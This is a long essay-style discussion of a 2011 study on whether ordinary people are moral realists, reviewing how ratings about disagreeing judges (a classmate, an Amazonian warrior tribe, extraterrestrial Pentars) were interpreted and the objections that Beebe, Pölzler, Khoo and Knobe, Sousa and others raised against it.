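The two ideas make different predictions about order. Suppose a student considers the Pentar first and then Sam. If she is a stable relativist, the Pentar shouldn't affect her answer about Sam, because a cultural relativist thinks that two classmates who disagree can't both be right. If thinking about Pentars has pulled her towards relativism, some of that effect should remain, and she should rate Sam lower than students who began with him did. The researchers gave the Charleston questionnaire in the orders needed for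 this comparison, but they didn't publish the comparison.

### Theories of what "wrong" means

Other philosophers explain the shift by the meaning of moral words. Beebe defends indexical moral relativism, on which "wrong" behaves somewhat like "I" or "here". If Beebe says "I am an epistemologist" and a plumber says "I am not an epistemologist", they don't contradict each other, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Similarly, in Beebe's theory, what "wrong" expresses depends on the moral standards in force where the speaker is. Suppose Jules says that stealing is wrong and Vincent says that it isn't. If they speak in settings with the same standards, one of them must be mistaken. If they live in cultures with opposed standards, both statements can be true. If they are talking to each other with no agreed standard about stealing, it may be unsettled what either has claimed.

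This fits the 2011 ratings, and Beebe argues that it also fits results that don't involve foreign cultures. People may be reluctant to say that someone is mistaken about abortion because their own society has no shared standard on it. People who argue to learn are more willing to let an opponent call into question standards they took for granted, which would explain why Fisher and colleagues found lower ratings among them.

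Khoo and Knobe have a closely related theory, designed to explain how two people can disagree when neither is incorrect. Suppose that Jim is talking with a Pentar, and that nothing has settled whether the conversation's norms are Jim's, which forbid stabbing strangers, or the Pentar's, which allow it. Khoo and Knobe count a moral sentence as true if it is true on every set of norms still under consideration, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "What Dylan did was wrong" is then neither true nor false. But in saying it, Jim proposes to drop the Pentar's norms, while the Pentar, in denying it, proposes to drop Jim's. These proposals are incompatible, because accepting both would leave no norms. The two therefore disagree, even though neither has said anything false.

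This explains why someone would deny that one of the two must be wrong. It fits less well with the other answer the 2011 question offered, that "both of them could actually be correct", because neither claim is correct while the norms remain unsettled. The theory fits that answer better when the judges never meet, as in the 2011 stories, since each can then make a true claim in a setting with its own norms. Khoo and Knobe present the theory only as proof that such an account is possible, and they invite others to propose better ones.

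Both theories are very flexible, because almost anything that lowers the ratings can count, after the fact, as unsettling the shared standards. A fairer test is to change how much agreement people think there is and see whether their answers change. Sarkissian reports that Goodwin and Darley did this by giving participants made-up figures on how many of their classmates agreed about a moral issue. The higher the supposed agreement, the more objective participants took the issue to be. Beebe's theory predicts this, but so does the suggestion of Ayars and Nichols that people treat consensus as evidence that a moral claim holds universally. Someone can think that every moral question has one true answer and still use the level of agreement to guess which questions have an obvious answer.

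Truth relativism, a different theory developed by the philosopher John MacFarlane, holds that "stealing is wrong" makes the same claim whoever says it, but that whether the claim is true depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Beebe imagines a third person, Winston, whose culture clearly forbids stealing. When Winston assesses the dispute between Jules and Vincent, he should call Jules's claim true and Vincent's false, wherever Vincent comes from. Participants in the 2011 studies were in Winston's position. They all belonged to a culture that forbids killing an unattractive child, so if they were truth relativists, they should have called the Pentar wrong as readily as they called Sam wrong. Truth relativism therefore predicts the same flat ratings as realism, which is why Beebe rejects it as an account of ordinary moral thought.

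A truth relativist might reply that participants may have assessed the classmate's claim from the classmate's standpoint and the Pentar's from the Pentar's, rather than both from their own. People do this when they say that someone was right by his own standards. But this explanation relies on the standards of the people making the claims, while MacFarlane's theory was supposed to add a role for the assessor's standards.

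The ratings are much weaker evidence about which kind of speaker-based relativism is right. On one view, "wrong" means the same thing whoever says it, but a claim is true or false by the standards of the person who makes it. Khoo and Knobe mention that they worked out a theory of this kind in an earlier draft, and it predicts the same ratings as Beebe's theory. Even Sarkissian and colleagues' own analogy doesn't favour "I" as the model for "wrong". Beebe notes that "winter month" has the same meaning in Norway and Australia, and that only the circumstances that make a sentence using it true are different. Sarkissian and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "relativism" in a broad sense and don't take up such questions.

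Metaethical pluralism is another proposed explanation. The psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright, who worked on the 2011 study, has defended it in later papers with other colleagues, and Pölzler reports that in one of their experiments 34 of 47 participants treated some moral issues as objective and others as not. Beebe objects that pluralists assume the questions in these studies measure objectivism directly, which he denies. He also argues that pluralism mostly restates the finding that people give objectivist answers some of the time, and that it doesn't explain what "wrong" means when they give other answers.

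It is a little unfair to say that pluralism only restates the data, because Wright and her colleagues also propose a reason for the pattern. They think that people treat an issue as objective when they want to close it to debate, and as non-objective when they want to leave room for dialogue. The 2011 study raises a more serious problem for pluralism. A pluralist about topics might be a realist about murder and a subjectivist about abortion, but Horace's act is the same whoever judges it, so someone who treats murder as objective should say that the Pentar and the classmate can't both be right. To explain the drop, pluralists would have to say that the same person treats the same act as objectively wrong in one conversation and not in another, which would make their view hard to distinguish from the contextual theories.

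The psychological explanation makes the fewest assumptions and is compatible with most of the others. Beebe's theory explains more of the data but depends on a claim about the meaning of "wrong" that the ratings support only indirectly.

### What would follow for realism?

If people's intuitions aren't uniform, philosophers have to reconsider an assumption they have long relied on. Gill argues in *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics* that much mid-twentieth-century work assumed that ordinary moral talk is uniform and determinate enough to settle whether, for example, moral reasons are absolute or relative. Pölzler separates two parts of this assumption. Determinacy means that a moral sentence has one definite kind of meaning, such as describing an objective fact. Uniformity means that all moral sentences have the same kind of meaning.

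Beebe sees uniformity as an advantage of his theory, on which "wrong" always works in the same way and the variation comes from the settings in which people use it. Pluralists give up uniformity, and Beebe finds it unclear how the same words could describe an objective property in one sentence and something different, or nothing, in the next. The philosopher Don Loeb takes seriously the possibility that ordinary moral thought is incoherent.

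None of this shows that realism is false. Realism is a view about what makes moral claims true, and whole populations can be mistaken about that. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, cites the philosopher Richard Joyce's example that widespread belief in witches didn't make their existence more probable. Likewise, relativism wouldn't be true just because a whole population believed it.

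A contextual theory of moral words does not rule out realism either. Khoo and Knobe imagine researchers who study the English word "here" by asking about two people in different places. One says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and the other says it is not. "Here" refers to a different place for each of them, so the language allows both to be right, but the speed of light is the same everywhere, so one of them is wrong. Similarly, a realist could accept that "wrong" refers to the norms of the setting and hold that every setting is subject to the same norms. Khoo and Knobe therefore count their results as evidence against the theory that a moral sentence expresses the same factual claim whoever says it, but not as evidence against objective moral facts.

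### The presumptive argument

The 2011 result counts more heavily against the argument that realism deserves the benefit of the doubt because morality seems objective to ordinary people. Sarkissian and colleagues distinguish three ways in which philosophers have responded to this supposed fact. Realists say that ordinary people are right, and error theorists say that they are wrong. Others, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, try to show that people can go on talking as if there were objective truths even though there are none of the kind that realists describe. If ordinary people aren't objectivists to begin with, the researchers suggest, all three groups may be working on a problem that doesn't exist. They suggest that philosophers should instead try to explain a practice in which people's views depend on how far they explore other perspectives.

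Hopster examines a version of the argument with three premises: that moral talk and practice have certain realist-looking features, that realism justifies those features better than its rivals do, and that a good theory of morality should justify them. The surveys bear on the first premise. The realist David Enoch lists six such features, two of which concern matters Sarkissian and colleagues studied. Enoch says people think only one side of a moral disagreement can be right. The ratings for the Pentar are direct evidence against this as a general claim, if the question works as intended. Enoch also says people comfortably apply their moral standards to others and don't withdraw them on learning that the others have different commitments. Hopster thinks the 2011 study counts against this too, but the evidence is less direct. Sarkissian and colleagues asked students whether two judges could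 both be right, but not whether a Mamilon or a Pentar who kills his child does wrong. A student might circle 1 and still condemn him.

Another of Enoch's features is that people accept certain claims about what would have been the case. For instance, if eating meat is wrong, it would have been wrong even if no one had ever noticed. Hopster observes that researchers hadn't tested this, so people could in principle give realist answers about such cases and relativist answers about Pentars.

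The other premises are open to doubt for reasons that don't depend on surveys. Hopster argues that anti-realists have their own accounts of why moral talk looks objective, and that nothing found so far suggests that ordinary people presuppose anything as specific as properties that exist independently of minds. He also asks why untrained people's views should carry weight here, when physicists give almost none to such people's views about particles. Even if moral demands feel as though they come from outside us, evolution might explain the feeling. P. Kyle Stanford suggests that people who felt bound by a norm and automatically demanded that others obey it found reliable partners more easily. If this fully explains the feeling, the feeling is not much evidence of moral facts.

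Realists can object that the surveys record quick reactions, whereas philosophers care about what people would say on reflection. Hopster accepts that the two may differ, but he guesses that quick answers are at least tentative evidence of considered ones, and he cites work by Weinberg and colleagues in which similar patterns persisted when people reflected more. The Charleston students, who saw all three cases, had somewhat more chance to reflect than the New York students did. Professional philosophers have reflected on the matter for years and still disagree, which also doesn't help the presumptive argument.

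The argument also gets little help from the experience of moral judgment, as distinct from the beliefs that a questionnaire records. Gill, in *Variability and moral phenomenology*, doubts that these experiences are universal and robust enough to give philosophers a reason to prefer one theory to another. The 2011 ratings can't confirm his doubt, because the researchers didn't ask participants what it feels like to condemn Horace.

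### Can people misapply a concept they hold?

The most direct realist reply is that the students made a mistake, since a person can have a concept and still apply it wrongly. Someone who calls a whale a fish has the concept of a fish, and biologists don't revise that concept to include whales. Perhaps "wrong" refers to an objective property, and the students who didn't think the Pentar had to be mistaken overlooked what follows from that. Hopster connects this reply with externalism about concepts, the view that features of the world help to fix what a concept refers to, so people can use a concept without knowing its real meaning.

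Such mistakes are plausible. Khoo and Knobe grant that the students' explicit theories about morality might have overridden their tacit grasp of moral language. A student who has learned that one shouldn't judge other cultures may say so on a questionnaire and then argue about human rights as if there were a fact of the matter. Beebe replies that the questions use very simple words and that his theory has the virtue of not attributing widespread linguistic error to participants. That is a reasonable preference, but the low ratings for the helicopter and the pasta show that a fair number of people do make mistakes on this kind of question.

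However, this reply also undercuts an argument for realism. If the world settles what "wrong" means and speakers may have no idea what that is, then what speakers say about morality is poor evidence for or against realism. The realist can no longer dismiss the students who called both judges right while citing those who called one of them wrong. The survey would not threaten realism, but the presumptive argument would lose its first premise, which appeals to how morality seems to ordinary people. Loeb adds that if a concept's real content is too far from what its users take it to be, the philosopher who analyses it has changed the subject.

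A realist could instead narrow the first premise and say only that clear wrongs seem objective to people. But Beebe points out that the 2011 researchers deliberately chose acts that they thought least likely to draw relativist answers. Killing a child for his looks is about as clear a wrong as there is, and the ratings still fell. The realist could narrow the premise again, to disagreements about clear wrongs between people who share a way of life. Most people do say that someone must be wrong in those cases, but a cultural relativist would say the same, so their answers are no reason to prefer realism.

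## Does "at least one of them must be wrong" ask about moral realism?

Cultural relativists would say that one of two classmates must be wrong about Horace, and so would several other kinds of anti-realist, some of them even when the second judge is a Pentar. This is because of the question's wording. If students took "wrong" to mean "not true", as Sarkissian and colleagues assumed, a student who agreed that "at least one of them must be wrong" thought that the two judgments couldn't both be true. Realists also believe that a true moral judgment is true whatever anyone thinks or feels, but a student can agree with the sentence without having any opinion about that.

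Beebe and Pölzler's main objection to the disagreement task is that its question does not ask about moral realism, and researchers took some time to see this. Goodwin and Darley had proposed that someone is an objectivist about an ethical claim if she takes it to be true and thinks that when two people disagree about it, at least one is mistaken. In *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, Beebe (2015) thought that they should have asked directly whether at least one person must be mistaken, without the word "surely" that the Princeton students saw. By 2021 he had concluded that he and his collaborators had been wrong to interpret answers to that plain question as expressing objectivism or relativism.

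### Driving on the left

Beebe illustrates the problem with a disagreement about traffic. Suppose Sophie thinks people should drive on the right and Sarah thinks they should drive on the left. Sarah is mistaken if both live in the United States, and Sophie is mistaken if both live in Britain. They can't both be right in either country, but nobody thinks the correct side of the road is an objective matter. If Americans changed their law and their habits, Sarah would be right. A realist denies that the wrongness of killing a child could change in a similar way, but the students weren't asked about that.

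Varying the judge's culture doesn't always reveal that a rule is a convention. Suppose the 2011 experiment had used the case of a man who drives on the left in Ohio. A classmate thinks he is doing something wrong, and a second judge, who is a fellow student, a visitor from London or a Pentar, thinks he isn't. Most people would presumably say that the second judge is mistaken in all three cases, because the rule that counts is the one in force where the man is driving. They would therefore strongly agree each time that at least one judge must be wrong, as a realist would, even though the rule is a convention. To reveal the convention, the researchers would have to vary where the man drives instead of where the judge comes from.

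A student who thinks killing is wrong wherever local rules forbid it would therefore look like a realist in the 2011 data. This view is close to agent relativism, and the experiment with the Rococar and the Pentar suggested that a fair number of people may be agent relativists.

### The ideal observer

Belief in the ideal-observer theory is harder to detect than belief that morality is a convention, because the theory gives the same answer for every judge and every place. Roderick Firth, who defended the theory in 1952, held that an act's rightness or wrongness depends on whether an ideal observer would approve of it. If such an observer would disapprove of killing a child for his looks, then the classmate is right, and Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar are all mistaken, whatever their own people think. Someone who accepts the theory should circle 7 in every version, just as a realist should.

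Firth's theory is nonetheless a form of anti-realism. Pölzler adopts Huemer's definition, on which a property is objective only if we can explain what it is for a thing to have that property without mentioning any observer's attitude towards the thing. This applies even if the observer is not human or does not exist. Firth's theory explains wrongness in terms of such an attitude.

Few of the students in New York were probably thinking of Firth, but simpler views with the same structure are common. Many people think that an act is wrong because God forbids it, and they should say that a Pentar who disagrees is mistaken. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, count this view as non-objectivist, though they grant that it is more often classified as objectivist. The classification affects how many people count as realists in a survey, since the Princeton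 students with the highest objectivism scores were those who grounded their ethics in God.

The difference between these views and realism matters for the presumptive argument, which starts from the claim that moral truths seem not to depend on anyone's attitudes. If a student thinks the Pentar is mistaken because any decent being would recoil from the killing, the student's answer doesn't support that claim. A researcher who only wants to know whether people think foreigners can be mistaken about morality could group these views with realism.

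### The missing answers

Pölzler recommends offering people four interpretations of a moral disagreement: one person is right and the other wrong, both are right, both are wrong, or neither is right or wrong. Students in the 2011 study could only rate how far they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong, rather than that both could be correct. Noncognitivists and error theorists therefore had no answer specific to their views.

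A student might agree with Ayer that calling an act wrong is like booing it. She thinks a boo can't be false, so she should reject the statement that one of the judges must be wrong and circle 1 for both Sam and the Pentar. She also thinks a boo can't be correct, so she doesn't believe that both judges could be correct. The researchers would correctly count her as a non-realist but wrongly call her a relativist. Beebe used questions that forced people to choose between "both correct" and "one mistaken", and this student would reject both. Pölzler worries that some people in her position choose the answer that researchers count as realist. The 2011 scale mostly avoids this problem, because a student can disagree with a statement without endorsing the alternative.

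More recent noncognitivists, such as Blackburn, would answer differently because they want to justify people's habit of calling moral opponents mistaken. Beebe points out that their theories therefore predict the same answers as realism does.

Beebe also considers a noncognitivist theory that would allow the answers to vary. Blackburn suggested that some moral sentences express attitudes towards combinations of attitudes. On this view, someone who says "If lying is wrong, then telling your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of telling your little brother to lie. Someone who says that one of two judges must be wrong might likewise be expressing disapproval of combining their attitudes. A student could then disapprove of the combination in Sam's case and tolerate it in the Pentar's. But the theory doesn't explain why anyone would be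 more tolerant when the judge is more foreign, so it would be compatible with any result, including the 2011 one.

Error theorists would be misclassified in the opposite direction. An error theorist thinks that no act is morally wrong, so the classmate who condemns Horace is mistaken. If "permissible" means only "not wrong", Sam is right. If it means that the act has some further moral status, Sam is mistaken too. Either way, at least one judge is wrong, so an error theorist should circle 7 whoever the second judge is. The researchers would then count her as an objectivist, although she believes in no moral truths. Goodwin and Darley's definition would exclude her because it also requires an objectivist to think that the moral claim is true. The 2011 question covers only disagreement.

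The table shows how supporters of these anti-realist views should answer.

| Anti-realist view | Rating for Sam | Rating for the Pentar | Label in the 2011 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules make an act wrong | High | High | Objectivist |
| Ideal-observer theory | High | High | Objectivist |
| Error theory | High | High | Objectivist |
| Ayer's noncognitivism | Low | Low | Relativist |
| Blackburn's noncognitivism | High | High | Objectivist |

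None of these views predicts lower ratings for the Pentar than for Sam, so misclassifying their supporters can't have produced the drop. But some of those supporters could be among the people who give high ratings throughout. In the simple model where every student circles 6 or 2, about 30% of the New York students answered as realists whoever the judge was. Some of them may have been error theorists or believers in an ideal observer, so 30% is the upper limit on the share of realists in this model, and the true share could be well below it.

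There is some evidence that the missing answers matter. Beebe reports a telephone survey he ran with David Sackris across the United States about disagreements over seven moral claims, for example that eating meat is wrong and that smoking marijuana is acceptable. Respondents could say that one belief was true and the other false, that both were true, that both were false, or that neither was true or false. Of the last three answers, "neither" was the most common. Beebe infers that the 2011 question was inadequate because it gave noncognitivists no clear way to express their opinion.

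That is a reasonable complaint, but the survey doesn't show that many Americans are noncognitivists. People may call a belief about meat "neither true nor false" because they think it depends on the circumstances, or because nobody can prove it. Beebe advises researchers to ask about noncognitivism more clearly, for instance by asking whether it is a fact that the act is wrong.

The missing "neither" answer also affects how we should describe the students who gave the Pentar low ratings. One of them might think that Pentars have no part in human morality, so that a Pentar's opinion about Horace is neither correct nor mistaken. She would rate the Pentar lower than Sam without believing that the Pentar is right by any standard. Sarkissian and colleagues describe the students in the extraterrestrial condition as tending to say that both judges could be right, but a low rating only means that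 a student disagreed that at least one judge had to be wrong.

### Pölzler's other worries

Some of the faults Pölzler lists affect only the earlier questionnaires. Goodwin and Darley counted it as a sign of objectivism if students called a moral statement true or false, or said that it could have a correct answer. But subjectivists and error theorists also think moral statements are true or false, so Pölzler argues that such answers could at best separate noncognitivists from everyone else. On this reading, 62% of the responses in the first experiment and 47% in the second were noncognitivist. Beebe doubts that "opinion" identifies even noncognitivists, since we ask for expert opinions in the belief that they are likely to be true. Goodwin and Darley's interpretation made their students look more realist than they were. The 2011 study didn't include such a question.

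Pölzler also warns against confusing realism with universalism, and this worry does apply to the 2011 question. A student who circles 7 for all three judges thinks the truth about Horace is the same for everyone who judges him, which is a universalist belief. As Pölzler and Wright point out, Rose and Nichols used the same task to measure universalism, and Ayars and Nichols likewise write about whether claims are universally or only relatively true. "Universalist" is a better description of the high ratings than "objectivist". Counting every universalist as a realist overestimates the number of realists.

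The confusion can also make a realist look like an anti-realist. A realist might think it is an objective fact that eating meat is wrong today but wasn't wrong for our early ancestors. If researchers asked her whether eating meat is always wrong, she would say no, and they could misclassify her. This probably didn't happen in the 2011 study, because both judges in its stories consider the same particular act, so even this realist should say that one of them is mistaken.

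Beebe describes a similar problem with polygamy. Someone might think polygamy is wrong in a society with no tradition of it and right in one where women greatly outnumber men, because she believes the objectively correct rule takes such circumstances into account. This could lower the ratings that realists give to general claims, including many in Beebe's own surveys. It is much less likely to have affected answers about a man who kills his child for being unattractive, since few circumstances would excuse that.

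Another worry is that participants may be answering with first-order moral judgments, which are judgments about whether an act is right or wrong. In Nichols's 2004 experiments, students could condemn hitting people only by choosing an option that Nichols counted as objectivist. The Princeton question had a subtler version of this problem. Suppose you believe a claim, and a researcher asks whether someone who thinks it is false is mistaken. Beebe observes that you may say yes simply because that follows from your own belief, without considering the nature of morality.

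Pölzler suggests repairing Nichols's question by replacing the two objectivist options with one statement, that either John is right and Fred is wrong or the reverse. The 2011 sentence is already close to this, because students don't have to say which judge is wrong. They could still agree with it because they think Horace did wrong and anyone who denies it must be mistaken. This would raise the ratings, probably by a lot, since the researchers chose acts that nearly everyone condemns. But the same reasoning applies to the Pentar as to Sam, so it should raise both ratings and can't explain why one is lower.

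The worry about what people mean by "true" is more serious. Realists and anti-realists argue about truth in the correspondence sense, in which a moral judgment is true if it correctly represents a moral fact. Pölzler notes that researchers hadn't tested whether ordinary people use the word this way. Some may call a judgment true merely to repeat it. To them, "the Pentar is wrong" means no more than "Horace's act wasn't permissible". If they condemn Horace, they should therefore agree in every version of the task that "at least one of them must be wrong". Their high ratings would make them look like realists, though they had expressed no opinion about moral facts.

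Other people may call a judgment correct when it fits into a coherent system of judgments. This could produce the 2011 pattern. The Pentars' way of life makes it seem consistent for one of them to think that Horace's act is permissible, whereas nothing in Sam's description suggests that his opinion of Horace belongs to such a system. A student who believes in objective moral facts but uses "correct" in this loose sense might therefore give a lower rating in the Pentar case than in the Sam case. Of all the worries on Pölzler's list, this one most threatens the inference from the drop in ratings to the conclusion that the uniform realism claim is false.

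The fifth study is evidence against this explanation, but not decisive evidence. The Duke students agreed much more that one person must be wrong about Napoleon's helicopter than about robbing the Red Cross, so they can't have thought that every sincere opinion is correct by its owner's standards. But they had read about the Mamilons' values and nothing about their views on European history, so only the belief about robbery had a system to fit into. Pölzler proposes a better test, in which researchers would describe three moral judgments (one that represents a moral fact, one that someone merely reaffirms and one that fits into a coherent system) and ask people which of them they would call true.

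Pölzler's last two worries matter less here. He criticises a later study by Wright for giving participants a page-long explanation that some sentences are neither true nor false, with examples about peanut butter ice cream and roller coasters. Such examples may lead people to infer that any sentence they often hear disputed is neither true nor false. The 2011 questionnaire did not include this kind of explanation, so it avoided this bias. Pölzler also doubts that participants always have a definite opinion behind the answers they pick, and he recommends asking them to explain their choices. This worry also applies to the 2011 study, but students who guessed would have pulled all three averages towards the middle of the scale and made the drop look smaller than it was.

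### Exclusion without mind-independence

Sarkissian and colleagues could accept much of the objection. They describe people's answers about their own culture as only "apparently objectivist". They think what matters is whether people still insist on a single answer when they consider radically different perspectives.

By varying the judge's culture, Sarkissian et al. learned something they could not have learned from a single question. Beebe agrees that the "at least one must be wrong" answer is a poor measure of objectivism by itself, but thinks that adding information about the judges' cultures let the researchers examine whether people think cultural differences matter. Pölzler likewise recommends that if participants say only one of two people from the same culture can be right, researchers should ask them about a disagreement between cultures and count those who change their answer as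 cultural relativists.

But Pölzler adds that participants who don't change their answer need further questions, because they may accept a response-dependence theory such as Firth's. So in the 2011 design, a changed answer is evidence that a person isn't a realist, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that they are. This doesn't undermine the researchers' main conclusion that people aren't uniformly realists. Most of the possible problems with the wording would inflate the number of apparent realists, and the researchers still found too few to suggest otherwise.

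Beebe, like Khoo and Knobe, still treats the ratings as evidence, but about exclusionary judgments rather than realism. Beebe calls the view that moral judgments always exclude their opposites "invariantism". In his account, a moral judgment has the same content and truth value whoever makes or assesses it. Philosophers who describe ordinary people as realists usually attribute two beliefs to them, invariantism and the mind-independence of moral truth. The ratings are evidence only about invariantism, but if people don't accept it, that description is false whatever they think about mind-independence.

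The dispute about moral language that Khoo and Knobe's experiments addressed also concerns exclusion. According to Finlay (2017), relativists cite evidence that many ordinary moral disagreements don't involve incompatible claims. If that is right, absolutists, who think the truth of a moral claim isn't relative to anyone's standards, have to explain it. He quotes Khoo and Knobe's view that a theory is in trouble if it predicts incompatible claims in every moral disagreement. That argument doesn't depend on whether the participants believe in mind-independent facts.

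However, we can't tell from the ratings how many people are realists. Suppose two students both circle 7 for Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar. One thinks Horace's act would have been wrong even if every being had approved of it. The other thinks it would have been fine if everyone had approved, but that the Pentar is mistaken because human beings are horrified by the act. Only the first is a realist, and none of the six studies included a question that the two would have answered differently.

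## Do the warrior tribe and the extraterrestrials distort the answers?

The 2011 stories were very odd, and critics suspect that some of the fall in ratings came from students' reactions to them and had little to do with their views on moral truth. Students may have found the stories funny, doubted that a Pentar could hold a moral opinion, wanted to be nice about foreigners, or felt too horrified to consider the question properly.

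The best evidence on these suspicions comes from Sousa and colleagues, who repeated the study with 615 American adults online and then changed the stories in further experiments. In the repeat study, the average rating was 5.8 for Sam, 4.9 for the Mamilon and 4.3 for the Pentar. All three differences were statistically significant. The drop is therefore real, but the critics disagree with the 2011 researchers about its cause.

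### The jokes

Pölzler calls the 2011 materials "inappropriately unrealistic and humorous" and counts this against their external validity, the degree to which a study's results carry over to ordinary life. In the comments on Knobe's essay for the National Humanities Center, Kevin DeLapp similarly worried that Mamilons and Pentars might put students in a playful mood, and that even killing a child for its looks might seem too silly for them to answer seriously. He wanted realistic examples such as rape or genocide.

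Few people seem to have treated the survey as a joke. Sousa and colleagues asked everyone to explain their answer and excluded only five people, two of whom had plainly not taken the survey seriously. Amusement can affect an answer without showing up in the explanation. But a comic story alone doesn't seem to make people say that both sides can be right, because Khoo and Knobe found that people said it less readily about Napoleon's helicopter than about the stabbing.

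In their second experiment, with 244 people, Sousa and colleagues removed most of the comic details. They left out the pentagons and the Mamilons' coming-of-age ceremony, and described the Pentars in a sentence or two as beings who feel no friendship, love, pleasure or pain. They also changed the question. An American condemned the killing or the stabbing, another judge said it was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong", and participants chose between three answers. The table gives the results, along with those of a third experiment with 238 people, which used only Pentars and the stabbing.

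| Judge who says the act is not wrong | Only the American who condemns it is correct | Both are correct | There is no truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: American student | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Second experiment: Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Second experiment: Pentar | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Third experiment: Pentar with human feelings who understands that stabbing hurts | 74% | 6% | 19% |
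| Third experiment: Pentar without feelings who understands that stabbing hurts | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Third experiment: Pentar without feelings who does not understand this | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Without the pentagons, the share of people who said that only the American was correct still fell from 82% to 53%. So the pentagons can't be the main cause of the drop, though the story still included the man who stabs people to test his knife.

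A stricter control would remove the invented peoples altogether, and *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* contains a suitable model. Participants read that two people from the same culture disagree about whether we have a moral duty to help the needy, then read about the same disagreement between people from different cultures, each of whom holds the dominant view at home. Researchers could give some participants this plain pair of stories, give others a version in which Sam and the Mamilon disagree about the same duty, and compare the drops in the two groups. If the drops were about equal, the exotic details would not matter.

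Answers about unrealistic judges still count against the claim that people are uniformly realist, because a realist thinks there is one correct answer about Horace whoever is judging him, including Pentars. The humour is a bigger problem for the researchers' own explanation, which is that people become more relativist as they seriously consider other ways of life. A student who is laughing at the Pentars isn't considering their way of life very seriously. Brian Leiter also pointed out, in reply to Knobe, that this explanation would show ordinary people to be relativists only if they do open their minds to such perspectives, and Knobe's essay gave little evidence that they do.

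### Can a Pentar think that something is permissible?

Michael Kremer, another commenter on Knobe's essay, doubted that Pentars could make judgments of moral permissibility, because they might lack the necessary concepts. Beings who kill each other whenever it helps the pentagon project may have a word for "useful to the project" but no word for "morally permissible". Students who took the Pentar's opinion to be about usefulness could say, without being relativists, that the Pentar is right about what is useful and the classmate is right about what is wrong.

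One reply is that the researchers told students that the Pentar thinks the killing is morally permissible. When we report a French speaker's opinion in English, we imply that our words fit her thoughts, so a student who takes the story at face value should assume that the Pentar has our concept of moral permissibility. But the description of the Pentars makes it hard to believe that one of them has this opinion, so a student might not take the story at face value.

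Khoo and Knobe offer a second reply. Their participants were almost as ready to say that an American and an extraterrestrial disagree as to say that two Americans do. This helps, but not enough, because their extraterrestrials are overheard in conversation and Jim answers them in English, so a shared language is easy to assume. The judges in the 2011 stories never meet. Khoo and Knobe deliberately set aside disagreement between people who are not talking to each other, partly because nobody can check for it by asking whether one could say "No" to the other.

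Their own theory also weakens the reply. On that theory, people can disagree just by making incompatible proposals. If the theory is right, someone could think that Jim and the Pentar disagree about how to treat people who stab strangers, and also think that they mean different things by "wrong". So people's willingness to say that the two judges disagree wouldn't show that the judges share a concept.

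The Mamilons avoid this problem, since nobody doubts that people in the Amazon have moral concepts, but they produce a smaller shift. The average rating was about one point lower for the Mamilon than for Sam in New York, and 0.9 lower in the replication by Sousa and colleagues. In the second experiment the difference was only eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .19), although with about 80 people in each group the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Without the Pentar results, the case against uniform realism is much weaker. An average drop of 0.9 points on the seven-point scale guarantees only that about 15% of people would rate the Mamilon lower than Sam, though the true share is probably higher.

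A judge can have moral concepts and still misunderstand the act. Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants imagined the distant judges picturing a different act, so when they repeated the 2011 study, they asked participants what they had assumed the second judge understood. One item was that the judge knew that Americans don't like to be killed, or that the passer-by didn't want to be stabbed. Average agreement was 5.7 for Sam, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar, so many people did assume that the distant judges understood what had happened less well.

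These assumptions explain only part of the drop. People who thought that the judge understood the victim's wishes gave higher ratings, by about 0.2 points for each point of agreement. After Sousa and colleagues controlled for this belief, and for whether people thought the judge knew that Americans consider such acts wrong, the Pentar's rating was still 1.1 points below Sam's, compared with 1.5 before, and the Mamilon's was still 0.7 points below, compared with 0.9. By this estimate, the assumptions account for roughly a quarter of the drop to the Pentar and a fifth of the drop to the Mamilon. The true share could be larger, because two questionnaire items measure people's assumptions only crudely. It could also be smaller, because people answered these items after giving their rating and may have been looking for reasons to justify it.

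The third experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers specified what the Pentar understood. When a Pentar without feelings did not understand that people dislike being stabbed because it hurts, 48% said that only the American was correct. When an equally unfeeling Pentar did understand this, 70% said so. One would expect this difference if many relativist answers about Pentars came from doubts about what Pentars understand. One participant in the second experiment wrote that a being without such feelings "would not be able to differentiate right from wrong", which is close to Kremer's objection.

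But the third experiment does not completely remove the effect of distance. Giving the Pentar human feelings as well as an understanding of the harm raised the objectivist share only from 70% to 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the other answers, though, "both are correct" was much more common for the Pentar without human feelings (23% against 6%). So the Pentar's strange psychology may still have mattered to some people who knew that it understood the harm. The Pentar with human feelings hardly tests cultural distance, because the researchers described it as having the same sort of psychology as humans and mentioned no unusual values.

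A cleaner test would use Pentars who understand pain, argue among themselves about right and wrong, and feel guilt when they break their own rules, but who sincerely conclude that stabbing a stranger is permissible. If people still gave them lower ratings than they gave Sam, neither missing concepts nor missing facts could explain the difference. The pebble control proposed in the comments on Knobe's essay would separately test how readily people reinterpret a Pentar's words.

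### Being nice about foreigners

Kazez, in the blog post *Evidence of Relativism?*, gives a simpler explanation, which is that students feel a duty to be nice about exotic people. Kazez recalls coming across the word "ethnocentrism" in ninth grade and hearing a lecture about tolerance on the first day of a college anthropology class, and thinks that children now get such lessons from elementary school onwards. Students taught this way would readily judge a classmate's opinion but suspend judgment about a Mamilon's, and they would be more reluctant to judge the more exotic the person was.

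To get around this problem, Kazez proposes a story in which the participant is the victim. You study abroad in Strangeland and work hard all semester, but Professor Strange flips a coin to decide whether you get an A or a C. A local student thinks this is permissible, and your classmate back home thinks it isn't. Kazez predicts that the ratings won't fall at all. In the first version, the locals believe that the coin reveals what a student deserves. Kazez noticed that this makes the dispute factual, and suggested that the locals might instead find grading beneath a professor's dignity. The story would be a good test of whether people remain tolerant of a practice that harms them, but it wouldn't show which of their reactions is their real view of morality, because self-interest can distort an answer as much as politeness can.

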